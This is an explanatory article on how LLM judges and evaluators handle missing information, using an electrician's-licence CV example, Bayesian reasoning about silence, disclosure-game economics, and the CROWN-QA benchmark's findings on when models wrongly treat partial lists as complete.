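# Missing information as negative evidence in language model evaluation

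## What does it mean to count missing information against something?

An evaluator counts missing information against something when it gives a lower score or a worse verdict because a relevant fact does not appear. This can happen when language models grade essays, check claims against documents, sort patients by urgency or screen job applicants, because the material they work from is often incomplete. It is a mistake in some cases but not in others.

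Suppose an electrical contractor advertises a job that requires an electrician's licence, and one applicant sends a CV that lists eight years of wiring work but no licence. The applicant may not have one, or may have held one for years and thought it too obvious to list. A language model asked to score the CV out of ten has broadly four options. It can mark the applicant down for the gap. It can overlook the gap and score the CV as if nothing were missing. It can fill the gap in, inferring a licence from the eight years of work and scoring the applicant as if licensed. Or it can flag the gap, reporting that no licence is listed and that the verdict depends on whether the applicant holds one.

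An evaluator can do more than one of these at once. The human annotators in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) ticked a box for insufficient information when a patient's message lacked important clinical details, but they still had to choose one of four urgency labels, using the safest reasonable interpretation. A single sentence can also both flag a gap and fill it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a prompt for labelling the sentences of a model's written reasoning. A sentence that notes an unknown value counts as being about missing information even if it also proposes an assumption, but a sentence that only states the assumption does not count. So "No licence listed, so I will assume one" flags the gap and fills it, while "Assuming the applicant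 is licensed" only fills it, and a recruiter could easily miss the assumption.

Some gaps don't deserve a flag because they cannot change the outcome. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, gives an example from HEART, a points score for patients with chest pain in which 0 to 3 points means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate. A patient has two documented points, and the result of a troponin blood test, worth zero to two points, is unknown. The total could be anything from 2 to 4, so the risk could be low or moderate, and somebody should ask for the result. If the patient had no documented points, the total could not exceed 2, and the risk would be low whatever the test showed.

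### The LLM judge and its scoring formats

An LLM judge is a language model that scores, ranks or passes verdict on a text, an answer, a person or a case. ("Evaluator" is the wider word, and takes in whole triage and screening systems.) The name goes back to the testing of chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used strong models such as GPT-4 as stand-ins for human raters and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the practice more broadly, as the use of language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions by predefined rules, criteria or preferences. They write it as

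E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the context (chiefly the prompt), ⊕ combines the two, P is the model and E is the resulting score, choice or label. The notation is simple but it helps with missing information. The gap is in x, and what the judge may do about the gap is often settled in C.

In the simplest format, the judge scores a single item without comparing it to others. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a rating from 1 to 10, with one line for reasoning and one for the integer. The judge can mention a missing licence in its reasoning, but anyone who collects only the integers won't see that comment.

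The judge can instead compare two items and pick the better. Gu and colleagues describe versions that force a choice, versions that allow a tie, and versions that separate "both good" from "both bad". None of these versions offers an answer quite equivalent to "cannot tell". Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Scoring each candidate separately takes less computation, but the scores may shift when someone changes the judge model.

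The third format is the rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one at a time. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 631 German student responses in economics and medicine, with 103 criteria in all. Replacing one human rater with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or improved agreement among the raters on 91 of the 103 criteria.

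Rubric judges commonly have just two verdicts, "met" and "not met". Under a prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), the judge returns 1 only when the response "clearly and completely satisfies the criterion", and partial satisfaction gets 0. The templates in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) also allow only a 1 or a 0. Researchers wrote both sets of prompts to check a model's responses, not CVs. But if a judge used this format to check whether an applicant holds a licence, an applicant who lists no licence would get the same 0 as one who writes "my licence was revoked". That 0 need not reflect any view the model has formed about the applicant, because the format has no verdict for missing information.

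Merging refuted claims with those the evidence can't settle hides more when unsettled claims are common, and they can be very common. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then had a judge check each claim against outside evidence and label it supported, refuted or insufficient. For GPT-5 mini, on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2% and was insufficient for 30.5%. A two-way check would have labelled nearly a third of the claims "not supported", and a reader might well have taken them for falsehoods, although the evidence was insufficient to judge almost all of them.

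Some graders do keep the cases apart. GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta that tests whether long answers contain the facts they should, has a judge decide for each fact whether the answer meets the check, partially meets it, misses it or contradicts it. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, give these verdicts the values 1, 0.5, 0 and −2. Within one tier of importance the score is

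s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

where M, P, S and C count the checks met, partially met, missing and contradicted. An answer that meets three checks and misses a fourth scores 3/4, or 0.75. If it contradicts the fourth check instead, it scores (3 − 2)/(3 + 2), or 0.2. The omission still costs a quarter of the marks, and here that seems fair, since a complete answer ought to contain the fact and this one does not. The electrician's CV is a different matter. An answer that leaves out a required fact really does lack it, while a CV that leaves out a licence leaves open whether the applicant has one.

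Adding a "cannot tell" verdict does not settle how missing information affects a score, because somebody still has to turn that verdict into a number. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that offers such a verdict, CANNOT_ASSESS, for submissions that contain too little information to judge a criterion. Suppose a rubric gives weight 4 to a licence and weight 3 each to experience and references, and an applicant meets the last two but doesn't mention a licence. If the toolkit skips the licence criterion, the applicant gets a perfect score of 6 out of 6. If it counts the criterion as zero, the applicant scores 6 out of 10, the same as if they were known to have no licence. The judge's verdict is the same in both cases, and only the toolkit's scoring setting differs. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026), also by Rao and Callison-Burch,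 surveys 24 papers on LLM judges and finds that some exclude such responses and some fold them into another label, almost never reporting this as a deliberate choice.

### Kinds of missing information

"Missing" covers several situations that an evaluator might reasonably treat differently. Silence means that the material contains nothing about the fact, not even that it is unknown, as when the electrician's CV does not mention the licence. A stated unknown means that the material explicitly describes the fact as unknown, unrecorded or undisclosed, as when a recruitment agency attaches a note reading "licence status not recorded". With a stated negative, the applicant writes "I do not hold a licence", so the information is not missing. This case matters because it is what people most often confuse with silence. Vera Zúñiga makes the same distinction in medicine, where "no mention of hemoptysis"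 (coughing blood) does not mean "no hemoptysis".

Information can also be missing for different reasons. The applicant may have forgotten to include it, had nothing to report, or never been asked. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) notes that a patient may not have mentioned a symptom simply because nobody asked about it.

Withholding is also different, because the person has seen the question and declined to answer it. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which five language models each had to choose one of three candidates. One candidate disclosed a disability, one said they had none, and one answered "I do not want to answer". The prompt told the models that the candidates had identical qualifications, education and experience. This is close to the comparison needed, but no candidate simply left the subject out, so the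 experiment can measure how models react to open refusal but not to silence.

Finally, information may be missing because an experimenter removed it. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started from a CV that met every required qualification for a job, removed between one and three of those qualifications at random, and labeled the result less qualified. A model that preferred the fuller CV was therefore correct by definition. This is a sensible test of whether a model notices qualifications at all, but it cannot show whether the model penalizes missing information too harshly, because the answer key already assumes that a candidate lacks any qualification the CV omits. Removing the license from the CV of a real electrician known to be licensed would test that.

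### Four versions of one case

An experimenter can test whether a judge penalises missing information by showing it four versions of the same case that differ only in the fact at issue. The scores below are invented.

| Version | What the application contains | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable fact stated | "Licensed electrician" | 8 |
| Unfavourable fact stated | "I do not hold a licence" | 3 |
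| Fact left out | Nothing about a licence | 4 |
| Fact stated to be unknown | Agency note: "licence status not recorded" | 6 |

If these numbers held up over many cases, they would show that the judge scores an applicant four points lower when the file omits the licence than when it states it, and almost as low as when the file admits the applicant has none. They would also show that the judge gives a higher score when the file says the licence status is unknown than when it doesn't mention the licence.

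They would not show that the judge has made an error. Some people who list no licence have none, so an evaluator that gave the silent CV an 8 would be treating a doubtful case as a certain one. Unless it is sure either way, a reasonable judge should land somewhere between 3 and 8. One can even work out what the scores imply. If the judge is in effect averaging the two certain cases, and p is the probability it gives to the applicant's holding a licence, then

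score = 8p + 3(1 − p)

and a score of 4 corresponds to p = 0.2, a score of 6 to p = 0.6. Suppose that half of the applicants who list no licence do in fact hold one. The silent CV then deserves 5.5, and 1.5 of the four lost points are an unwarranted penalty, meaning the part of the deduction that silence does not justify as evidence. If only a fifth of them hold one, the 4 is exactly right. (The right figure turns on how often licensed applicants leave the licence out, compared with unlicensed ones.) The averaging is itself an assumption. An employer who would face a fine for sending out an unlicensed electrician might have good reason to score doubtful cases below the average.

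The gap between 4 and 6 is not plainly irrational either, although neither version shows whether the applicant has a licence. The agency's note suggests that somebody failed to record the licence status, whereas the bare CV leaves open the possibility that the applicant had no licence to list.

A score of 8 for the CV that doesn't mention a licence would be harder to interpret. The judge might have overlooked the gap or assumed the candidate had a licence, and we couldn't tell which from the score alone. The judge's written reasons might help, though Rao and Callison-Burch caution that such explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations.

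A gap as small as the one point between 3 and 4 could be noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats a judge's consistency over repeated runs as something to measure separately from its score. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, presented the same qualifications in several styles and layouts, excluded any variant that altered the underlying evidence, and still found unstable decisions across six open-model set-ups. Adding or deleting a sentence about a licence changes a CV's presentation as well as its content. The experimenter therefore needs many cases, several wordings of each version and repeated runs.

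The method for doing this at scale already exists. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) randomised the attributes of candidate profiles and estimated how much each one changed the model's score relative to a reference profile. A skill somewhat different from the one required lowered the score by 0.3 points, and a distant one lowered it by 0.7. An experimenter could add "not mentioned" and "stated as unknown" to the possible values of an attribute and estimate their effects in the same way.

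Asking the judge for the probability that the applicant holds a licence would make its implied belief easier to check. A judge is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A judge abstains when it declines to give a verdict because the information does not settle the matter. Abstaining differs from flagging because a flag can accompany a verdict. How often a model abstains may depend partly on how the experimenter presents the question. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tests this by adding "Unknown" to the permitted answers, and by replacing that word with "Indeterminate" while keeping the question the same.

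## When is silence good evidence against something?

Silence is evidence against a claim to the extent that somebody would have mentioned the fact if it were true. If nearly every licensed electrician lists the licence on a CV, a CV without one is strong evidence that the applicant is unlicensed, but if hardly any of them do, it is very weak evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the effect.

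Let π be the share of all applicants who hold a licence (the "prior") and m the share of licence holders who mention it. Suppose for now that applicants without a licence never claim one, and never volunteer that they lack it. A silent CV then comes either from a licensed applicant who left the licence out, which accounts for π(1 − m) of all applicants, or from an unlicensed one, which accounts for 1 − π. So

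P(licensed | silent) = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)]

Suppose the prior probability that an applicant has the licence is 0.5. If 80% of holders mention it, the probability that a silent applicant has one is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. If only 10% mention it, the probability is 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47, which is close to the prior. If a licence holder should score 8 and anyone else 3, a silent applicant's expected score is about 3.8 in the first case and 5.4 in the second. The invented judge who gave the silent CV a 4 would be exactly right if 75% of holders mentioned the licence.

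If a judge raises the scores of applicants who mention a licence, it must also lower the scores of those who don't. The forum post *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains that the prior is a weighted average of the probabilities with and without the evidence, so if one is above the prior, the other must be below it. If half of the applicants are licensed and 80% of those mention it, then 40% of all applicants score 8 and the other 60% score 3.8, which gives the correct average of 5.5. If the judge gave the silent applicants 5.5 instead, the average would be 6.5, a full point too high.

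The strength of silence as evidence that an applicant is unlicensed depends on how much more often unlicensed applicants are silent than licensed ones. A few false claims make little difference when most licence holders mention their licence. If 80% of holders mention it and nobody lies, unlicensed applicants are five times as likely to be silent. If a tenth of unlicensed applicants falsely claimed to have one, they would still be 4.5 times as likely to be silent. But if a tenth of unlicensed applicants lied and only a tenth of holders mentioned their licence, both groups would be silent equally often, and silence would be no evidence either way.

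### The dispute over absence of evidence

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the well-known slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" about intelligent life on other planets, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used it in 2002 about weapons in Iraq. Logic textbooks have long listed the related argument from ignorance as a fallacy. In this argument, someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true.

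Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is often false. If bear tracks are more likely when a bear has visited a cabin than when none has, then finding no tracks in the snow around it lowers the probability that a bear visited. This holds only if the person looking isn't already certain that a bear came and takes account of everything else they know. In Stephens's example, someone who knows that a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks learns nothing from the smooth snow.

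The person must also have looked. Someone who never goes outside will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, and failing to study a drug's side effects is no evidence that it has none. A language model may be working from a truncated file or may miss a line, and the more likely this is, the weaker its failure to find a licence is as evidence that there is none.

How much difference does a failed search make? Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, gives a formula for archaeologists who want to know whether people lived at a site in some period. Let p be the probability that the site contains a trace of the period if people did live there, q the probability that it contains a stray trace even if they didn't, and α the probability that excavators find a trace that exists. The strength of an empty-handed search is

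R = (1 − αq) / (1 − αp)

which is the probability of finding nothing if nobody lived there, divided by the probability of finding nothing if somebody did. Settlements leave so much pottery and stone that Wallach at first sets p to 1. For a careful excavation with α = 0.8 and q = 0.1, R is 4.6. Fossils are much harder to find, and with α = 0.1 R is only 1.1. The licence example gives nearly the same pair of numbers: 5 when most holders mention the licence and 1.1 when few do.

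The formula also shows how much careless reading weakens silence as evidence. Suppose 80% of holders state the licence, but the judge, working from badly scanned CVs, notices only half of those statements. Then αp is 0.4 and R falls from 5 to about 1.7. The chance that an applicant holds a licence when the judge finds none rises from 0.17 to 0.375.

Archaeologists treat missing remains as evidence. In the 1930s Judith Marquet-Krause dug at Et-Tell, the supposed site of the biblical city of Ai, and reported remains from before and after the Middle and Late Bronze Ages but none from those ages. This convinced many scholars that the events at Ai described in the Book of Joshua had not happened, and a larger excavation thirty years later confirmed the gap. The remains from other periods strengthen the case because they suggest that remains survive there and that excavators can find them. Similarly,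 a job applicant whose CV lists a forklift certificate, a first-aid certificate and a driving licence, but no electrician's licence, gives a recruiter more reason to doubt that they have one than an applicant who lists no certificates at all.

Historians are warier of the argument from silence, which infers that an event did not happen because no surviving document mentions it. Wallach quotes the historian David Henige on the five steps by which we learn of an event: someone must witness it and record it, and the record must survive, be found and make sense to its finder. If each step had a 70% chance, we would learn of a real event only about 17% of the time, and silence would be weak evidence against it. The argument is stronger when the author meant to give a complete account and was unlikely to overlook the event. Most historians think Marco Polo went to China even though his book does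 not mention the Great Wall.

The philosopher Douglas Walton defends some arguments from ignorance on much the same grounds. He considers such an argument reasonable if one can truthfully add "if it were true, I would have evidence of it". The psychologists Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir report experimental support for a Bayesian explanation of why people accept some of these arguments and not others. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) extend the idea from missing observations to missing arguments. They argue that, under certain conditions, the lack of any argument for a hypothesis is a good argument against it.

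So the disagreement is narrower than the slogan suggests. Elliott Sober, whose model Wallach adapts, accepts that a missing fossil is some evidence that two species had no common ancestor, but considers it very weak. Michael Strevens objects that the strength of the evidence depends on background assumptions, such as where an intermediate species lived and how well its bones would have lasted, and that scientists may reasonably disagree about these. This is probably the more serious objection for anyone who has to give a score. If two recruiters both use Bayes' rule, but one puts the mention rate at 80% and the other at 10%, their scores for the same silent CV will differ by about 1.5 points. Few employers have measured the rate.

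Brewer defends inferring from silence in geology, even where the evidence is thin, because it gives researchers a framework for investigating the assumptions behind the inference. That is a good reason to follow up on an applicant's missing licence, but a much weaker reason to deduct points for it, because a geologist can revise a hypothesis later, while a rejected applicant has usually gone elsewhere.

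### Complete lists and informative gaps

Database designers also have to decide how to treat missing information, because a query usually has to return something definite. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguishes two assumptions. Under the closed-world assumption, if the system cannot prove a basic fact from the database, it treats the fact as false. Under the open-world assumption, it gives only the answers it can prove, and a missing fact remains unknown. The closed-world assumption suits an airline's flight database. If the database lists no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, the airline doesn't fly that route. The assumption mostly doesn't suit a CV, because a CV leaves out many facts about its owner, such as whether they have children or can swim.

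In terms of Bayes' rule, the closed-world assumption sets the mention rate to 100%, so silence lowers the probability to zero. The open-world assumption has no exact counterpart because it leaves the question unanswered and assigns no probability.

Most real sources are closed on some subjects and open on others. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) surveys ways of handling this, including "partial closed-world" semantics, under which a database is open by default but somebody can declare particular parts of it complete. An application form with the instruction "list every trade licence you hold" is similarly declared complete for licences, but not for hobbies. Coverage is how much of a question's subject a source claims to include. The benchmark CROWN-QA tests whether language models can use coverage to tell when an absence justifies a "no".

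Statisticians call data "missing at random" when, given everything else on record, the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing value. Despite the name, the gaps need not be haphazard. Suppose older applicants skip a form's "licensed: yes or no" box more often than younger ones, but within each age group licensed and unlicensed applicants skip it equally often. If 80% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones are licensed, an older applicant who leaves the box blank still has an 80% chance of being licensed. The evaluator should use the applicant's age and ignore the blank.

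A gap is informative when its probability depends on the missing value. For example, people list the licences they have on their CVs, so an unlisted licence is evidence that they don't have it. A gap can also be favourable evidence, as when hospital staff don't record the vital signs of mild cases. An evaluator that treats every blank as a bad sign would wrongly take those missing records as evidence of severe illness.

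### Senders who choose to stay silent

The calculations so far use a fixed mention rate for electricians. But people often decide what to mention based on how they expect the reader to react. Madsen and Yousefi, who study why failing to deny an accusation sounds like an admission, suggest that a source is often silent because its motives conflict. For example, someone who wants to persuade but would rather not lie may say nothing.

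Economists study this in disclosure games, in which a sender can prove a fact or withhold it but cannot fake the proof. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces the classic result to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). Suppose sellers have goods that vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and each seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost. If buyers paid the average, 0.5, for goods of unproven quality, every seller above 0.5 would produce the proof. The silent sellers would then average 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 would produce it too, and the silent average would fall to 0.125. This process, called unravelling, ends only when buyers pay 0 for unproven goods. Buyers can therefore reasonably assume the worst of a silent seller, because a seller with better goods would have proved their quality.

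Unravelling depends on the buyer knowing that the seller has something to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. The explanation is that a manager who knows nothing cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for uninformed. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) call this the "benefit of doubt".

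The value of that benefit can be worked out. Let q now be the share of senders who have no evidence to disclose, and τ the value that a rational receiver puts on silence. Informed senders disclose if their quality is at least τ and otherwise keep quiet. With disclosure free, an equation in Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, reduces to

q(μ − τ) = (1 − q) ∫₀^τ F(x) dx

where μ is the average quality and F(x) is the share of senders with quality below x. When quality is uniform from 0 to 1, μ is 0.5 and the integral is τ²/2. Solving for τ gives

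τ = √q / (1 + √q)

If half the senders hold evidence, q is 0.5 and silence is worth about 0.41. If 90% hold evidence, q is 0.1 and silence is worth about 0.24. As q approaches zero, so does the value of silence, as in the classic result.

This hurts senders who have nothing to disclose, because the receiver cannot tell them from senders who are hiding something. Their average quality is 0.5, but the receiver's estimate is too low by about 0.09 when half of all senders hold evidence and by 0.26 when 90% do. In the 90% case, they still make up nearly a third of the silent group.

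It is doubtful how far these models apply to an applicant facing an LLM judge, because they assume that the sender knows what the receiver is looking for and how the receiver will interpret silence. An electrician who has no idea that an LLM will search the CV for a licence doesn't fit that assumption, so the ordinary mention rate is a better guide. Disclosure may also have costs that the receiver can't see, such as the time it takes to get a certificate verified. Bertomeu and colleagues allow for such private costs and find support for them in company earnings forecasts, which include a good deal of bad news that the classic models without random costs would rule out. Even free disclosure may not benefit the sender. For example, a buyer who proves how much a product is worth to them may just lead the seller to raise the price.

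Unlike the simple calculation, however, the games account for how applicants respond to a penalty. If an employer starts marking applicants down for silence and they hear about it, more licensed applicants will list their licences, so silence becomes stronger evidence that an applicant has no licence. A penalty that was unwarranted when the employer introduced it could therefore become accurate later, though only among applicants who had heard about it.

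### Low scores that need no inference

Sometimes an omission is itself a fault. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to clean a bathroom with bleach, and the answer doesn't warn against mixing bleach with ammonia. A judge can mark the answer down without asking whether the chatbot had information about the danger, because the user needed the warning and didn't get it. Missing checks lower the score in GAMUT's formula for the same reason. However, using the score for another purpose, such as judging what someone understands, requires an inference from silence. An exam answer that leaves out a required step should lose the marks for that step, but before concluding that the student doesn't understand it, the teacher must ask how often students who understand the step forget to write it down.

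A rule can also place the burden of proof on the applicant. If a licensing office requires a certificate by Friday and none arrives, the office can refuse the application without believing that the applicant is unqualified. The refusal means only that the applicant hasn't shown the qualification, however likely they are to have the certificate. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears the burden, so missing evidence of guilt favours the defendant.

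An LLM judge can't determine from a CV alone who bears the burden of proof. Someone has to decide that and state it in the prompt, and it's only fair to tell the applicants too. The judge's wording also matters. When a CV doesn't mention a licence, "no licence shown" is accurate, but "unlicensed" could be false, and a later reader may take it as established.

### Unequal chances to disclose

Some people have fewer chances than others to disclose a fact, and a penalty for silence falls hardest on them. Wallach describes a parallel in archaeology. Nomads carry few belongings and leave few remains, so finding nothing at a site is poor evidence that no nomads camped there. An archaeologist who expected nomads to leave as many remains as a walled town would wrongly conclude that much of the desert had been empty.

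Suppose two colleges train equal numbers of electricians, and half the applicants from each hold a licence. One college tells its graduates to put the licence at the top of the CV, and 80% of holders do. The other gives no advice, and 10% of holders mention it. A judge that uses the overall mention rate among holders, 45%, will give every applicant who doesn't mention a licence a score of about 4.8. The score should be 3.8 for those from the first college and 5.4 for those from the second, so the judge scores the first group a point too high and the second more than half a point too low.

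Using a separate mention rate for each college answers only part of the objection. Stephens's condition about using everything one knows requires separate rates, so the judge misapplied Bayes' rule by not using them. With separate rates, the scores are right on average, but licensed graduates of the first college average about 7.2 and licensed graduates of the second about 5.6, because so many of the second group receive the score for silence. The two groups are equally qualified, and the judge now makes no error of inference. If they were nationalities instead of colleges, the law might well forbid an employer to treat them differently.

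A better reply is to give every applicant the same chance to disclose. If the form asks everyone "Do you hold a licence?", the advice that one college gave its graduates no longer matters, and an applicant who leaves the answer blank has less reason to complain. This seems right for a licence, since the employer needs to know and the applicant loses little by answering.

Silence works less well as evidence about facts that people may have good reason to keep private. Ali and colleagues discuss the worry that letting insurance customers disclose genetic information would in effect compel them to do so, because insurers would draw conclusions about anyone who declined. But their own analysis finds that a customer may end up better or worse off, depending on which equilibrium the market reaches. In 2008, the US Congress prohibited health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results.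 An evaluator under a similar rule has to disregard both the fact and the silence about it, even if this makes its scores less accurate.

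## Can models tell when an absence justifies a "no"?

Small language models can often tell whether an absence justifies a "no" when the wording makes a source's coverage explicit. When they have to infer the coverage from the kind of document, they tend to treat a partial list as a complete one. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark CROWN-QA to test this. Every question is about something that does not appear in the material, and the model must choose between "no" and "unknown".

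A "no" is correct only if the evidence is complete for everything it claims to cover, S(E), and everything the question asks about, S(q), lies inside S(E). Otherwise the answer is "unknown". In effect, the model has to work out for each source whether the closed-world assumption applies.

In one example, the question is whether any paper in any track of a fictional conference, MLConf 2024, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model gets the same list of titles in three versions of the example, and none of the titles contains the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown", because the search may have missed a paper. If it is the official index of the main track only, the answer is also "unknown", because a paper in another track could have the phrase in its title.

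This rule is stricter than Bayes' rule. Suppose there was a 50% chance that such a paper existed, and the keyword search would find it 90% of the time if it did. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, so "no" is the better bet. CROWN-QA marks that answer wrong because the search results don't establish it. Some of the errors below may therefore be reasonable guesses, although the question in the prompts is whether the absence justifies a negative answer, not which answer is more likely.

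### How CROWN-QA varies coverage

The main part of the benchmark has 2,500 pairs of invented examples about student records, grant eligibility, drug contraindications, legal rules and conference proceedings. The two examples in a pair have the same question and facts. Only the description of the coverage differs, so that the right answer is "no" for one and "unknown" for the other. A model that always gives the same answer will be right half the time, so Min and colleagues also count how often a model gets both examples in a pair right.

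In half of the pairs, the "unknown" version has a partial list. In the other half, it has a scope mismatch, meaning that the evidence is complete for a scope that doesn't cover everything in the question, like the main-track index. The mismatch may be in the period, population, attribute or level of a hierarchy.

The examples express coverage in four ways:

- Explicitly, as in "this is the complete list".
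- In a paraphrase, such as a reference to the official registry.
- Implicitly, through the type of source alone. A "master index" counts as complete and a "highlights digest" as partial.
- Adversarially, with a prominent mention of a complete source that does not establish that the list on display is complete. A note might mention that a full index exists, for instance, and then give some titles without explaining where they came from.

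### Two kinds of error

Over-closure means answering "no" when the evidence is partial or covers the wrong thing. Under-closure means answering "unknown" when the evidence is complete and covers the question. The table gives the over-closure rate and then the under-closure rate, in percent, for the three models Min and colleagues tested.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
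| No rule given | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule given | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, with "unknown" if in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, with a second check | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Certificate, with reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

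Without the rule, all three models made more over-closure errors than under-closure errors. Some of the over-closure may come from confusion about the task, since that prompt did not define its labels, CERTIFIED_NEGATIVE and UNKNOWN. But over-closure remained common, especially for Gemma, after the prompt explained when to use each label. All three are small models, and larger ones may do better.

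### Partial lists mistaken for complete ones

Partial lists caused more over-closure than scope mismatches did. Without the rule, Haiku answered "no" to both versions in 68% of the pairs with a partial list, but in 13% of the pairs with a scope mismatch. The figures were 57% and 15% for Qwen, and 98% and 54% for Gemma.

The models did worst when only the type of source indicated the coverage. In one such pair, the question is whether MLConf 2025 published a paper whose title contains "structured prompt plans", and the evidence is three titles without the phrase. The complete version attributes the titles to the master index of the proceedings, and the partial version attributes them to a highlights digest. On pairs like this, with the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku got 93% of the complete versions right but 22% of the partial ones. Qwen got 92% and 16%, and Gemma 99% and 7%. With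 the same prompt, all three models solved more than 94% of the pairs with explicit or paraphrased coverage.

The high scores on the complete versions overstate how well models can tell when an absence justifies a "no". Without the rule, Gemma answered "no" whatever the source was, showing no sign of distinguishing a master index from a digest. It therefore got every implicitly complete version right and every implicitly partial version wrong.

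Min and colleagues used four kinds of partial source (activity feeds, update bulletins, highlights digests and briefing summaries). Under the four main prompts, no model got more than 32% right on any of them, so the problem wasn't limited to one odd phrase. The correct labels come from the settings that generated the examples, not from human readers, and readers might disagree with a few. Still, there is little reason to expect a highlights digest to list every paper.

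Implicit coverage is probably the most important case for an LLM judge. A CV or a set of patient notes seldom comes with a statement of how complete it is, so the judge has to infer that from the kind of document. CROWN-QA has no CVs or scoring tasks, so it can't show how much a judge would mark an applicant down after wrongly assuming a CV was complete.

### What the prompts changed

Telling a model to be cautious mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Instructing Qwen to answer "unknown" if in doubt halved its over-closure rate but more than doubled its under-closure rate. Asking Qwen to check its first answer had an even larger effect in the same direction, but the same request made Gemma answer "no" more often.

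Step-by-step reasoning improved overall accuracy when the prompt gave the rule, but while Qwen became more accurate on complete evidence, it became 11 percentage points less accurate on scope mismatches. When the models combined reasoning with a certificate (a structured answer, explained below), accuracy on the adversarial partial lists fell by 30 points for Qwen and 37 for Haiku, but rose by 20 for Gemma.

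Min and colleagues conclude that prompting redistributes the errors without consistently removing them. This is a little too pessimistic about the overall rates. Compared with no rule, the rule plus reasoning lowered both error rates for Qwen and Haiku, and it cut Gemma's over-closure by two-thirds while raising its under-closure by four points. But no model got both halves right in more than 18% of the implicit-coverage pairs under any of the seven prompts.

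### Where the error begins

The model writes down the steps behind its verdict in a certificate. The certificate has three fields: what the question asks about, what the evidence covers and how completely, and whether that coverage is complete for the question. A program then compares each field with the correct answer and attributes any error to the earliest wrong field.

The errors most often began with a wrong description of the evidence, which accounted for 50% of Qwen's 858 errors, 45% of Haiku's 606 and 72% of Gemma's 1,438. For example, a model might describe a highlights digest as a full list of papers, which would justify a "no". About a quarter of each model's errors began with a wrong description of the question.

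In the remaining cases, the model described both correctly and still drew the wrong conclusion. This happened in 31% of Haiku's errors and 26% of Qwen's, but in only 1% of Gemma's. A better explanation of the rule would therefore probably help Gemma little, since its conclusions nearly always fitted its own mistaken descriptions. The fields contain only what the model reports, which may not reflect how it reached the answer. But they give a human reviewer specific claims to check, such as that a list is complete.

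### Conference proceedings and drug labels

Min and colleagues also built 533 sets of questions from real documents, about half from the proceedings of language-processing conferences and half from US drug labels. Each set has one question and three extracts, none of which contains the phrase the question asks about. For the proceedings, the question covers two collections of papers. One extract lists all the titles in both, another lists all the titles in only one, and the third lists some titles from each. The extracts therefore differ in text as well as coverage, so this comparison is less controlled than the one using invented pairs.

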